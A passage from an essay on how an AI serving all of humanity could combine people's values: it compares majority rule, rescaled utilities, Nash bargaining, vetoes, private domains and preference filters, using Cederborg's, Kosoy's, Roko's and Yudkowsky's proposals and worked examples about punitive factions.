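Counting every option equally gives two futures that differ only in the position of one flowerbed as much weight as two completely different ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues assume equal weights only in the simplest version of their argument. In general, they propose weighting each option by the decision-maker's prior credence, meaning how probable it seemed before any evidence. People have different priors, so comparing people requires a single fixed set of probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that adding up people's preferences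 requires this anyway.

With such weights, Bob's range is about 1/√p, where p is the probability of his favourite outcome. If p is one in a million, his range is about 1,000, enough to outvote 500 ordinary people. To outvote 8 billion, he needs p to be below one in 2.6 × 10^20. A vague wish is unlikely to be that improbable, but each added detail with a fifty-fifty chance halves the probability. For someone who insists on one exact successor, down to the last parameter, p would easily be low enough.

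Grouping similar outcomes would limit Bob's power. If the AI sorted all futures into a million equally weighted kinds and ignored the differences within each kind, Bob's range would be about 1,000, and nobody's could exceed about 1,400. But somebody would have to decide which differences were too small to count, and people who cared about those differences would lose their say over them. Even without grouping, Bob's range falls to about 1,000 if he is a little less strange than Cederborg supposes and likes one future in a million almost as much as his favourite.

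Another method rescales everyone's utilities to the same range, with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. Bob's favourite is then worth only 1 to him, and the others outvote him. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this method because of cases like that of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Equal ranges make one lie as bad under the second theory as the ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so she must not lie even to save her family from a murderer. Equal variance gives the utilitarianism more weight because its extreme outcomes are rare. It also helps Bob, because only one outcome is good for him.

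Scaling everyone's values to equal ranges also weakens people who have something terrible to fear. In the example of the hundred people and four possible futures, each of the 99 values the best future at 1, an empty future and harmless control by the punitive person at 0, and a hell at −100. On a scale from 0 to 1, the step from harmless control to the best future is worth only 1/101 to each, or 0.98 in total. The punitive person values harmless control at 0.5, so the best future wins. But if the hell is worth −1,000 to the 99, their total falls to about 0.1, and he gets control of everything. If values are scaled to equal variance instead, with the four futures counted equally, he gets control once the hell is worth less than about −190 to the 99.

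His wish for a hell weakens him here. If he wanted only harmless control, it would be worth 1 to him on the new scale, and he would get everything even if the hell were worth only −100 to the others. He would then win only because the others feared a hell that nobody wanted. If the AI removed the hell from the list of possible futures, the 99 would win by 99 to 1. Weighting futures by probability would help a good deal with equal variance, since a very improbable hell adds little to the variance unless it is terrible enough to offset its low probability, but it would not help with equal ranges.

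According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about the same research, every rescaling method that avoids both waste and a dictator has this kind of flaw, where an option that nobody chooses can change the result. All such methods also reward lying. An AI that could read people's wishes would detect anyone pretending to be like Bob, but people would still have a reason to become more like him beforehand, just as a group that expects to bargain has a reason to cultivate its hatreds.

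### Who gains from each rule

Majority rule favours any united majority, and summing utilities scaled to equal variance favours single-minded people. Neither method gives people who want others to suffer concessions for holding back, whereas bargaining with a lottery as the default favours a small faction that wants severe harm. A united majority controls the future whether it wants a hell or a park, and Bob would get his exact outcome even if it were harmless. But Bob, or a majority that wants a hell, can cause far more suffering than a faction that settles for resources.

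How dangerous each rule is depends partly on which of these people exist. Some people say they want others to suffer forever, so a designer has to expect punitive factions in any large population. Nobody knows whether a majority would still be hostile after its values were extrapolated. If it were, majority rule would let it harm the minority as severely as it liked, even if its preference for doing so were weak. A perfect Bob may not exist, but summing rescaled utilities over billions of people is safe only if none of them comes close to being one.

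## Vetoes and separate domains

Under majority rule and summed utilities, a person's safety depends on how many others want to hurt them and how strongly. Another repair guarantees each person something that no number of others can take away, such as a veto over changes that leave them worse off or sole control over part of the future.

### Nobody worse off

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, proposes something like a veto in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). He would use very capable AI only for limited tasks, such as supplying clean water or preventing a catastrophe, and only for a limited time. He thinks the tasks should be as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens, partly because engineers and governments need to feel good about the work. The AI would look for the Nash bargaining solution, with a random dictator as the disagreement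 point.

Cederborg commented that a few fanatics could dominate such a bargain, as in parliamentary CEV. Dalrymple replied that his dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. A dictator who hates heretics couldn't have them tormented, because that would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

In the example of the hundred people, this removes the punitive person's leverage. Suppose a world without superintelligence is worth 0 to everyone, like an empty future. If the punitive person wins the draw, he can't choose a hell for everyone else, so he takes harmless control of everything. The lottery is then worth 0.99 to each of the others and 0.005 to him, which is what they would get if he had harmless control of 1% of resources for certain. Nash's rule gives him that 1%, compared with 3.0% when a winner can do anything. He would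 also get 1% if he wished nobody any harm.

The restriction forbids net losses, but it allows harm that is offset by gains. If the punitive person valued only the others' suffering and won the draw, he could spend 1/101 of all resources on a hell and the rest on the best future. Each of the others would gain 100/101 from that future and lose 100/101 to the hell, so nobody could veto the plan.

### Twenty cakes

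The punitive person in that example doesn't care whether the others flourish. Many people who hate heretics presumably also dislike seeing them do well, and this greatly increases what is lost through a veto. A reader illustrated this in a comment on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* with nine heretics and one fanatic who each have a cake. An AI can make up to twenty more cakes and can torture people. A heretic's utility is the cake they get minus the torture they suffer. The fanatic's utility is the cake he gets, plus the heretics' torture, minus the cake that goes to heretics.

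The reader pointed out a Pareto improvement. If each heretic gets one new cake and the fanatic gets eleven, each heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. The reader didn't think this split was especially fair, but preferred it to a parliament with no such restriction, where the fanatic could vote for unlimited torture.

The fanatic needs nine cakes to make up for the heretics' nine. He can veto any plan that gives him fewer, so he ends up with 11 of the 20 new cakes. If he didn't mind the heretics having cake, each of the ten people would get two. His objection therefore gains him nine cakes, although he is no more satisfied than a harmless person would be with two.

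The reader gave the eleven cakes as an example of a possible deal, but Nash's rule selects that deal if the ten bargain as individuals and nobody gets new cakes without an agreement. Dalrymple's restricted lottery leads to the same deal. A heretic who won would have to give the fanatic ten cakes in order to take the other ten. The division depends on how much the fanatic minds.

| How much the fanatic minds a cake going to a heretic, compared with his enjoyment of his own | His new cakes | Each heretic's new cakes |
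|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | 2 |
| Half as much | 8 | 1.33 |
| As much | 11 | 1 |
| 9 times as much | 18.2 | 0.2 |
| 99 times as much | 19.82 | 0.02 |

The second row may describe a fair number of people. The reader later cited a survey in which over 20% of people said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would get two. Anyone who meant this must value the other person being punched at least half as much as they dislike being punched themselves.

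Each additional fanatic also increases the compensation needed for every cake a heretic gets. With two fanatics and eight heretics, giving a heretic one cake requires giving each fanatic one too, so each heretic gets two-thirds of a cake and each fanatic gets 7⅓. If 1% of a population of 8 billion felt this way about every cake, giving one to a heretic would require giving 80 million to fanatics. Real resentment probably doesn't grow in proportion to the number of happy heretics, since few people would mind eight billion of them eight billion times as much as one.

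If two people resent each other strongly enough, no deal exists. Suppose Gregg and Jeff each mind the other's cake twice as much as they enjoy their own. If Gregg gets one cake, Jeff needs two to make up for it, then Gregg needs four more, and so on. If either gets any cake, at least one of them will object.

### Bob, who can't be paid

The reader reasoned that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, so the gains from a deal are probably large enough to outweigh their hostility. Cederborg replied with the example of Bob, who thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and that an AI that neglects this duty is unethical. Bob would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the future, however much cake he gets. If at least one heretic refuses to be punished, every plan for the AI leaves either Bob or the heretic worse off than having no AI, so no Pareto improvement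 exists.

The reader objected that heretics go unpunished today, so Bob would lose nothing if an AI continued to leave them alone. The reader added that Bob tolerates other trade that benefits heretics, and that he might stop caring about heresy once extrapolation had taught him the truth about the universe. Cederborg answered that Bob compares two futures with unpunished heretics, and only one of them has an unethical AI in charge.

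According to Cederborg, Bob's morality is made up of common attitudes. Many people think that a firefighter who ignores a burning building is a bad person, that wrongdoers must not get away with what they did, and that it matters who holds power. Few people combine these attitudes as rigidly as Bob does, but one person like him among billions is enough to block everything.

The reader was still only 20% confident that people like Bob would leave no Pareto improvements. The reader gave a 20% chance that Bob's view would not survive extrapolation, a 50% chance that some plan would avoid offending him, such as creating an AI unable to punish anyone, and an 80% chance that the extrapolated delegates would find a brilliant solution. If the three were independent, the chance of failure would be only 8%, but the reader said the numbers were neither stable nor precise.

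Cederborg thought Bob would see building an AI that can't punish as the same as refusing to punish. He also didn't think cleverness would help. If one person demands something that another refuses, a cleverer AI will only be more certain that they can't agree. Delegates who could use tricks to get round the restriction would make things more dangerous, because the fanatics' delegates could use tricks too.

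### How the exchange ended

The reader eventually realised that the comparison was with a world without superintelligence, and agreed that Cederborg's argument was "100% correct". Even if the AI found no Pareto improvements and did nothing, Bob would be worse off, because the AI's existence would offend him.

The reader then suggested comparing every plan with what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. Bob could no longer object to the AI's existence, since it would exist either way. Cederborg replied with Bob2, who agrees with Bob about everything except that he doesn't think an AI that never acts is a person or is in charge of anything. Bob2 finds the default acceptable and considers any action by an unethical AI worse. The reader found this objection much less convincing and thought that the choice of default was no longer the biggest problem.

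A terrible default doesn't guarantee a deal either. Cederborg imagined a default in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they were on fire for as long as possible. Gregg and Jeff belong to different religions, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Neither will tolerate any relief for a heretic, so at least one of them would object to reducing anyone's pain. Cederborg admitted that such people would be much rarer than people like Bob.

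The reader conceded that when some people want the opposite of what others want, very likely no Pareto improvement exists, and suggested ignoring such wishes. Cederborg agreed that this was a different and more interesting idea, and that his doubts about finding a good default did not apply to it. He still expected vetoes to block everything, even if they came from people who wished nobody harm.

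He gave the example of Intef and Ahmose, who follow the religions of two different periods of ancient Egypt. Builders once took the stones of an older temple to build a newer one, which was later destroyed. Intef believes that anyone who can must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Both would rather lose the stones in an accident than have somebody knowingly fail to rebuild the right temple. If the AI does nothing, a misaligned AI will later destroy the stones and kill everyone, and both men would count this as an accident. Each would therefore veto any plan that didn't rebuild his temple, although most people wouldn't care which one the AI rebuilt.

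Cederborg had not thought deeply about people like these two, and he conceded that they would have no special advantage in a negotiation, because they have no hell to threaten anyone with. A veto gives them power that a parliament wouldn't, because any objection counts, even if few people share it or it has little to do with anyone's safety.

A blocked AI at least hurts nobody, and the reader thought it important that the procedure fail this way if extrapolation didn't change Bob. But how harmless this is depends on what happens after the AI is blocked. In Cederborg's temple example, everyone dies. Elsewhere he asks what would have happened if somebody had built an AI to guard against all other AIs and it could never approve anything.

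The designers would then be tempted to leave out the people who can't be bribed. *A list of core AI safety problems* might allow this, since it asks only for plans that come as close as possible to Pareto improvements. Cederborg warned that people who are just barely possible to bribe would then dominate the outcome, and the table supports him. The fanatic who minds 99 times as much takes nearly all the cake, while a slightly more stubborn one would be left out.

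Denying some people a veto also removes their protection. Suppose only Bob and an altruist named Dave have vetoes, and Bob regards half of humanity as heretics. Dave wants people's lives to be as good as possible on average. If the world without superintelligence is worth 0 to everyone, Dave would accept a future worth +1 to half of the people and almost −1 to the other half, because the average would still be above 0. Bob would insist on something similar, so the heretics would suffer under a plan that neither man would veto.

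### Two bargains in a row

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, suggested a procedure that gives people a guarantee without letting them veto one another's happiness. Her first idea was a single bargain among everyone alive that assumes everyone dies if they don't agree. She chose this default because she expects a misaligned AI to kill everyone if nobody builds an aligned one. Each person would get something better than death, but she noted that Nash's rule might not give much more than that to a famous person whom millions wanted to hurt. Someone also asked what would happen if a large group wanted to simulate a particular person to punish them, and only that person and a few others objected.

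Kosoy answered with a two-stage procedure:

1. The AI writes each person's utility as a function of their own experiences, other people's experiences, and everything nobody can observe directly.
2. It rewrites the function as if everyone else always had the experiences that this person would most like them to have. In symbols, u(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) becomes the maximum of u(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible x′, where xᵢ stands for the person's own experiences, x₋ᵢ for other people's, and y for the rest. Kosoy called this "denosing".
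3. Everyone bargains using the rewritten functions, with everyone dying as the default.
4. The AI works out how much the resulting agreement is worth to each person according to their original function.
5. Everyone bargains again, using the original functions and with the first agreement as the default.

In the cake example, the fanatic's rewritten function assumes that the heretics have no cake and suffer as much torture as he would like, so he can bargain only over his own cake. If everyone finds dying equally bad, the first bargain gives two new cakes to each of the ten. This is worth 2 − 18 = −16 to the fanatic under his original function, so he wants to change it in the second bargain. But he would have to give a heretic one cake for each unit of torture, which is worth only one cake to him, and he would also resent the heretic having that cake. Everyone therefore keeps their two cakes.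 The fanatic's resentment gains him nothing, because he can no longer use it to block the first agreement.

The second bargain allows people to trade. If Alice and Bob each have something in their own part of the future that the other finds awful but that they don't care much about, they can agree to remove both.

The first bargain can still fail because of people like the other Bob, who objects to an unethical AI being in charge. The rewriting doesn't remove his objection, because it isn't about what anyone experiences, and he might prefer that everyone die. For people who block every agreement, Kosoy suggested a stronger version that also assumes everything unobservable is as they would like it. Another participant noted that the AI couldn't apply this to everyone, since somebody's wishes have to decide the unobservable things. Applying it to anyone too willing to let talks fail might also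 discount the concerns of altruists who worry about futures full of suffering. Kosoy was willing to apply it to people who would really choose extinction to prevent suffering, but thought there were few of them.

### An experience with a victim in it

The same participant found a harder problem. Suppose Ann wants to experience Ben's suffering in every detail. This is a wish about her own experience, so the rewriting does not change it. But an experience that detailed may contain a working simulation of Ben, and the simulated Ben would suffer.

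If the procedure treats the simulated Ben as part of Ann's experience, the first agreement includes his suffering. The real Ben enters the second bargain with this as the default and can stop it only by offering Ann something she prefers. If he can't, the simulation goes ahead despite his horror. If the procedure instead treats the simulation as a person with Ben's interests, Ann may get the opposite of what she wanted. The participant's example was someone who wants to experience Hitler's suffering and instead experiences Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

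Kosoy hoped for a mathematical theory in which a person's own wishes could not extend to running other people's minds. Almost any experience would then satisfy Ann's wish, because the theory would let her count anything as a simulation of Ben. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic, but admitted that the theory she had in mind still had bigger problems. The participant also doubted that it would stop Ann from asking for strong evidence that Ben was really the one suffering.

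Someone could also want to become the victim. In the participant's example, a person who is tired of life and thinks Ben deserves to suffer makes ten billion copies of himself, who all later turn into suffering Bens. Ben has no obvious right to forbid what other people do to themselves, though it is hard to say whether a being with Ben's mind and memories is still someone else.

### A domain for everyone

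*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) resembles Kosoy's private futures but is simpler and doesn't involve bargaining over the whole future. Each person would have an AI advocate that works out what they would want on reflection and builds them a utopia of their own. People who like each other could combine theirs. A few rules would apply everywhere, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it", and nobody could use a utopia as a weapon. Anyone created inside one would have to consent enthusiastically to being created.

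If the rules hold, a punitive owner has no leverage over anyone else's share. In the example of the hundred people, he gets 1% of resources like everyone else, and neither his hatred of the others nor their fear of him changes that. Bob would hate the arrangement, but nobody needs his approval. Roko thinks that most people care more about having a place of their own than about how the whole universe turns out, and that conflict would be rare because few people pursue enemies who live far away.

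A punitive owner can still create victims inside his domain, though not every punitive owner would want to. Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment usually wishes there were fewer wrongdoers, so he has no reason to create more. A sadist who enjoys the sight of suffering might be happy with unfeeling images. The danger comes from people who want real suffering and don't mind who suffers, or who hate a whole type of person. Kosoy's procedure allows the owner to create people of low status and dominate them, although he would need consent to simulate anyone already alive. She agreed that this could be bad, but still preferred it to everyone dying.

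The victims can't object because they don't exist yet. In Kosoy's view, only people alive when the AI starts should take part in the bargain, and others will be safe if those people care about them. Suppose the punitive person among the hundred spends his 1% on a hell for newly created people. He values it as much as harmless control of 2%, so anyone who wants to stop him must give him at least another 1%. A single objector would have to hand over their entire domain. If all of the other 99 objected, each would have to give about a hundredth of their own domain, and the punitive owner would end up with twice the share of a person who had never wanted to hurt anyone.

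In the comments on his proposal, Roko suggested a different way to object. If an owner spends resources on a computation, anyone else could stop it by giving up the same amount, and the AI would destroy both amounts. Objectors would give up as much to stop the hell as they would to buy the owner off, but the owner would lose his resources instead of doubling them. An owner who expected this would switch to something harmless without demanding anything in return.

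Objectors could use the same power against harmless people. Cederborg considered ten people who need very little to live on. They could burn nine of their ten shares to stop everything in the domains of nine people they dislike, which would kill those nine. They could also threaten one person after another until nine had chosen death over obedience. Similarly, 55% of the population could burn 45 of their 55 shares to wipe out the other 45% and still have 10% of all resources left. Roko wanted to forbid threats. Cederborg replied that the ten people were not bluffing, so a ban would only make them act without warning.

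### Victims designed to consent

Cederborg's main criticism was that an owner's advocate could obey every rule and still hurt people elsewhere. Suppose Bob wishes nobody harm but believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate creates OldSteve, a version of what Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to be created, so he consents enthusiastically. OldSteve then suffers terribly because of how his own mind works, though nobody tortures him. Steve regards OldSteve as himself in an important sense and would be horrified, but he may never find out.

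Roko first replied that the AIs enforcing the rules would be strong enough to control the advocates. Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement, and argued that nothing in the rules forbids creating OldSteve. He compared the situation to building an AI that wants to escape from a box and then trying to design a box with no holes.

Roko then proposed a "cosmic block", in which the AI would delete Steve from Bob's memory so that Bob's advocate couldn't know Steve existed. Cederborg answered that the advocate would still believe in a duty to find and punish any heretics there might be, and could look for traces of them in other people's lives. Deleting a person also means deleting every conversation about them. If Bob nearly fell out with a friend over Steve, he would no longer know why the friendship had cooled. The AI would then have to work out what Bob would want on reflection from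 a badly damaged memory. Roko also accepted that Bob's advocate could create someone similar to Steve without knowing about him.

Roko suggested telling created people honestly about the other domains and letting them leave, an idea he borrowed from the blogger Scott Alexander. This would help victims whose owner had kept them in ignorance or fear, but OldSteve doesn't lack information. His creator chose his values, so he would presumably refuse to leave, just as he agreed to be created.

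Roko admitted he had no fully satisfactory answer. He expected many people to want a utopia full of others who look up to them, and he didn't see a clear line between such a place and a cruel one. In one example, a lonely man fills a volcano lair with devoted companions who have no other purpose in life. They might be better off elsewhere, but if a rule forbade creating them, they would miss an existence they would have enjoyed. Roko thought the best line might be informed consent, perhaps with a test of how much of a created person's life is miserable. The misery test could protect OldSteve, whose consent proves nothing, but it would require the AI to inspect every domain and overrule owners because of what they wanted to do there.

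## Leaving out wishes to harm others

Vetoes and private domains limit what other people can do to a person. Another kind of repair has the AI ignore certain wishes or certain people. If the AI never counts a fanatic's wish that heretics suffer, the heretics' delegates don't have to make concessions to him. But it is hard to say exactly which wishes to ignore, and the people who hold them may not accept being overruled in this way.

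### A say over wishes about oneself

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg keeps the parliament and its lottery but counts a wish about a person only if it is a concern for that person's wellbeing or if that person approves of the AI taking it into account. He presents this condition as a starting point for many possible designs, since "about" a person and "wellbeing" still need definitions, but he thinks any common-sense definitions would stop the fanatics.

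In the example of the hundred people, the punitive one values a hell at 1 because the other 99 suffer in it. None of them approves, so the AI treats the hell as worth 0 to him. He still likes harmless control, so his delegate votes for that, and the lottery is now worth 0.99 to each of the others. They have no reason to give him more than the 1% of resources that a harmless person would get. Under Nash's rule with the lottery as the default, he got 3.0%, and his share grew with the severity of the hell. Under Cederborg's condition he gets 1%, no matter how severe a hell the AI can devise. The heretics' delegates no longer face a chance of the maximum punishment, so they have no reason to vote for a lesser one.

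Under this condition, a participant who values only the others' suffering has no wishes that count. Nash's rule still gave him a hell on about 0.01% of resources when the default was an empty future, and the condition removes even that. It also removes the advantage of holding a grudge. The fanatic who minded heretics having cake gets two of the twenty new cakes, like everyone else, instead of eleven. A designer would have to decide how a delegate with no remaining wishes votes, because a delegate indifferent between all futures might vote for a hell as easily as for anything else.

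Ignoring wishes to harm others does not prevent strategic threats. In Nash's threat game, a person who wishes nobody harm can try to extract concessions by committing to create a hell if bargaining fails, and he has no hostile wish for the AI to ignore. To stop him, the AI would also have to ignore anything people would do only to influence the bargain.

Wishes that count as concern for Steve's wellbeing don't need his approval, and this could let in some unpleasant ones. An inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls is, by his own account, concerned for their wellbeing. If he is wrong about souls, his extrapolated delegate will know it. But some people might know all the facts and still believe that hardship makes for a better life, so they would want hardship for Steve's sake even though he would refuse it. If the AI required Steve's approval for these wishes too, it would have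 to ignore friends who want an addict to recover when the addict doesn't want to.

### Dave's knuckles

Cederborg calls any AI that does what a group wants a *Group AI*, however it combines the members' wishes. He claims that no such AI can give each person a meaningful say over which wishes about them it adopts. If he is right, requiring such a say would replace the idea of serving humanity's will rather than repair it.

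*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* uses the example of Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to remain a person who likes it. Everyone else wants him to stop being that kind of person, and the AI can change him without side effects. People agree about everything else and feel equally strongly about the knuckles. Nobody has any views about personal autonomy, or about whether the group should get its way. Everyone, including Dave, agrees that the group's will is to end the knuckle cracking. An AI that does what the group wants will therefore change Dave, so it cannot also give him a say over wishes about himself, because that would mean leaving him alone.

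Cederborg also thinks that what is good for a group can be bad for its members, just as what is good for a person can be bad for their cells. For example, a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer may want none of his cells to survive, and nobody would take this as a sign that the AI had misunderstood him.

The argument about Dave is valid if "what the group wants" means what nearly all of its members want. But a country whose constitution protects private life can also claim to do what its people want. Cederborg insists that a group has no will apart from the ways of combining its members' wishes, so it is hard to see why the result of a method that protects individuals shouldn't count as what the group wants. He accepts that some cases are unclear, but considers Dave's clear because everybody in it agrees on what the group wants.

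The example also omits the wish to leave other people alone, which many real people have and a Group AI would count. And the dispute is over something small. Suppose a hundred people bargain under Nash's rule with an empty future as the default. They all value the same future at 1, and each person on the losing side of the dispute about Dave's knuckles loses 0.01. The Nash product is 0.99 if the AI changes Dave and 0.99^99, or about 0.37, if it leaves him alone, so it changes him. But if the change took away more than about half the value of Dave's future, the rule would give him some chance of keeping his habit. Under the same rule and default, a punitive person can lower everyone else's outcome by only about 1%, even if he wants a hell, so a procedure can override Dave about his knuckles and still protect him from torture.

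Cederborg replies that Steve has no reason to expect protection from a procedure that gives him no say over wishes about him, even if nobody can think of an example where it would hurt him. Parliamentary CEV was a fairly popular proposal for years before Cederborg found the problem with it. His suspicion of new procedures seems wise, given how differently the lottery, majority rule and summed utilities go wrong. He concedes that a say over wishes about oneself isn't enough to make an AI safe, but he calls it necessary, and the example of Dave doesn't establish that.

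### A check by the contributors

Yudkowsky discusses a different repair in Arbital's entry on CEV. It is meant for the case in which 90% of people would want to own artificial people as slaves. Those who had funded, built or tolerated the AI could inspect the result before letting the AI act on it, but they would be tempted to override it for bad reasons. If the ancient Greeks had built such an AI, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat in the future it planned. Yudkowsky suggests letting the contributors' extrapolated selves do the checking instead:

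1. The AI works out everyone's CEV. If any of the extrapolated people worry about the coming check, it deletes the worry, so that the check can't influence the result.
2. The AI extrapolates only the contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and lets them accept or reject the result without changing it. It removes any thought that they might prefer the next stage, so they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.
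3. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone alive, but leaves out every part of a person that would not care about others or consult their wishes if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback too. If they reject it as well, the AI shuts down safely.

The check would do little to reduce a punitive faction's leverage. If the first stage gave the punitive person harmless control of 3.0% of resources, the contributors might think this unfair, but they would hardly find it too horrible to allow. They would be much more likely to reject a hell. The faction at least couldn't trim its demands to get them past the contributors, because the AI deletes worries about the check.

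The fallback would remove the faction. It would also remove a harmless egoist who wants everything for himself and is indifferent to everyone else. Under Cederborg's condition, both would keep their seats and get 1%. A retributivist who cares about most people but wants murderers to suffer would probably pass, and the AI would count his punitive wish.

Yudkowsky defends the fallback as poetic justice. If Alice would ignore everyone else given the power, she cannot coherently complain when the contributors ignore that part of her. This is a good answer to someone who thinks power entitles people to do as they like, but a weaker one to a fanatic who believes only the righteous may act alone. He can consistently object when heretics act alone, and the contributors can reply only that he is wrong about who is righteous.

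Cederborg points out that any check by an extrapolated judge depends on extrapolation working properly. If a flawed method gives a result that is terrible for everyone, the contributors' extrapolated selves may be flawed in the same way and approve it.

### Older filters

Philosophers and economists had proposed similar exclusions long before anyone applied them to AI. Harsanyi's "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", which Sen and Williams included in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, defends a utilitarianism that satisfies people's preferences except those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Harsanyi thought that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. In his view, malicious people still belong to the moral community, apart from the malicious part of their personalities,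 and Yudkowsky's fallback also leaves out parts of people.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin left out much more. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone gets themselves, from *external preferences*, which concern what others get. Suppose a city must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the city counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from other people's wishes as well as their own, which Dworkin regarded as double counting. The objection applies to kind wishes as much as to cruel ones. Dworkin thought that ordinary votes mix the two kinds of preference too thoroughly to separate, and that people therefore need individual rights. An AI that could read everyone's wishes might be able to separate the two kinds.

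The economist Yew-Kwang Ng also argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, whether altruistic or malicious, except where it affects their own welfare. His approach would still count the pleasure a sadist gets from watching someone suffer, because that pleasure is part of the sadist's welfare.

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences" and contrasted it with the usual liberal method of forbidding certain results. Forbidding the hundred people to agree to a hell would leave the punitive person his leverage as long as the default lottery includes one.

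The filters treat the same wishes quite differently.

| Wish | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Cederborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sadist wants Steve to suffer | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| A retributivist wants a murderer to suffer in prison | Depends on whether it is resentment | Ignored | Ignored unless the murderer approves |
| Neighbours find Dave's knuckle cracking annoying and want to change him | Probably counted | Counted | Ignored unless Dave approves |
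| A friend wants Steve to recover from an illness | Counted | Ignored | Counted |
| A fanatic wants to build a cathedral on his own land | Counted | Counted | Counted |

Dworkin's filter has a serious drawback for a procedure that decides the whole future, because it excludes wishes to protect others as well as wishes to harm them. Yudkowsky expected a minority that cares strongly about animals to protect them, but Dworkin would ignore that minority's wish because it concerns what others get.

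### When everyone agrees and the rule says no

A procedure that gives people the last word on their own affairs can reject an outcome that everyone prefers to the one it chooses. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argued that society should let people sleep on their backs or their bellies as they please, even if a nosey majority objects. He then showed that no procedure can meet three modest conditions at once: it works for any preferences people might have, it ranks one outcome above another whenever everyone prefers it, and it gives each of at least two people the last word on at least one choice between two outcomes.

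Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom he calls Prude and Lewd. Prude would rather nobody read the book, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even better if Prude had to. The three conditions lead in a circle:

1. Prude has the last word on whether he reads the book or nobody does, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it.
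2. Lewd has the last word on whether he reads it or nobody does, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it.
3. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it.

Under Cederborg's condition, the procedure ignores what Prude and Lewd want each other to do, so Lewd reads the book, although both would rather Prude did. The economist Julian Blau proved that Sen's conflict arises only when people have such nosey preferences. A filter that ignores these preferences therefore avoids the conflict, but it can still choose an outcome that nobody likes best.

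Nosey preferences can also be hostile. In an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Alice loves blue and hates red, while her neighbour Bob loves green and hates yellow. They hate each other so much that each would accept a house in the colour they hate if the other had to do the same. If each chooses for themselves, Alice's house will be blue and Bob's green, but both would prefer Alice's to be red and Bob's yellow.

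Cederborg's condition still lets Alice and Bob make a deal, because wishes about a person count if that person approves. Alice can approve of Bob's wish about her house in return for his approval of her wish about his house. This resembles Gibbard's own solution, in which people may give up their rights by contract. Neither gains leverage from the deal, since each starts with a house in their favourite colour and can refuse. Two enemies could also agree to make each other miserable, but only if both preferred that to being left alone.

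Sen thought that liberty might ultimately depend less on voting rules than on people coming to respect one another's choices. Extrapolating people's values might lead some of them to that respect, but a designer would still need a rule for the others.

### Retribution and justice

Harsanyi's filter requires someone to distinguish malice from a sense of justice. Experimenters can do this by designing the situation. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes games in which players can burn each other's money, sometimes at a cost to themselves. Such behavior looks like spite, envy or malice, unlike "altruistic punishment", where people pay to punish someone who broke a social norm. But fanatics who regard heresy as a terrible crime see themselves as altruistic punishers. To rule them out, the AI would need a list of real wrongs, and whoever wrote the list would decide which hatreds count as justice.

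A reader of Cederborg's 2025 post thought that any way of combining many people's values has this problem. The reader argued that resolving disagreements requires value judgments, so a designer is really aligning the AI to their own idea of the good, and "the nominal society is just a society of you."

Cederborg's condition needs no list of wrongs, because it ignores just and unjust punitive wishes alike. The AI could still lock up a dangerous man, since other people's wish to be safe is about themselves, but it would have no reason to make him suffer. The rapist who is too ill to be dangerous would go to his tropical island, as long as this protected the public as well as prison would. Many people would find this outrageous, but the condition rules out their view from the start. The rapist himself could approve of his punishment if he came to believe he deserved it.

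To respect retributivists, a designer could make an exception for punishments that most people approve of, but this would again expose minorities to a hostile majority. The AI could instead count punitive wishes only up to a limit. If it counted no wished-for harm as more bad than the best future is good, then by the earlier formula a punitive 1% could extract at most 2% of resources. Someone would still have to choose the limit, and the victims would have to accept some punishment or give up a small share of resources to avoid it.

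### Restating the wish

A commenter on Cederborg's 2025 post proposed deleting every wish to thwart another person's preferences just because that person has them. The AI would still count a wish that Dave stop cracking his knuckles, but not a wish that he suffer. If someone liked the sight of burning heretics for its own sake, the AI could show it to him in augmented reality.

Cederborg replied that hostile wishes can take many other forms. A man he calls George thinks it would be nice if all heretics received some specific treatment, which they would happen to find unbearable. He could also leave the details to the AI by asking for whatever treatment he himself would most regret, without mentioning the heretics' feelings. Others want an ethical AI in charge and think an AI that spares heretics is unethical. All of these wishes would still count under the commenter's rule. They don't need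 to be strong, because a faction's leverage depends mainly on how much others fear what it wants.

Cederborg's own condition handles George's case, because it depends on whom a wish is about and not on the reason for it. The wish for an ethical AI is harder to handle, because it is formally about the AI. To exclude it, the AI would have to notice that the wish is also about how heretics fare. One possible test compares two futures that differ only in how Steve fares. If Bob judges the AI differently in the two, that part of his judgement is about Steve, and the procedure can ignore it. But Bob might care about the AI's character whether or not any heretics exist. The test wouldn't exclude this wish, although the only way to satisfy it might be to build an AI that would punish any heretics it found.

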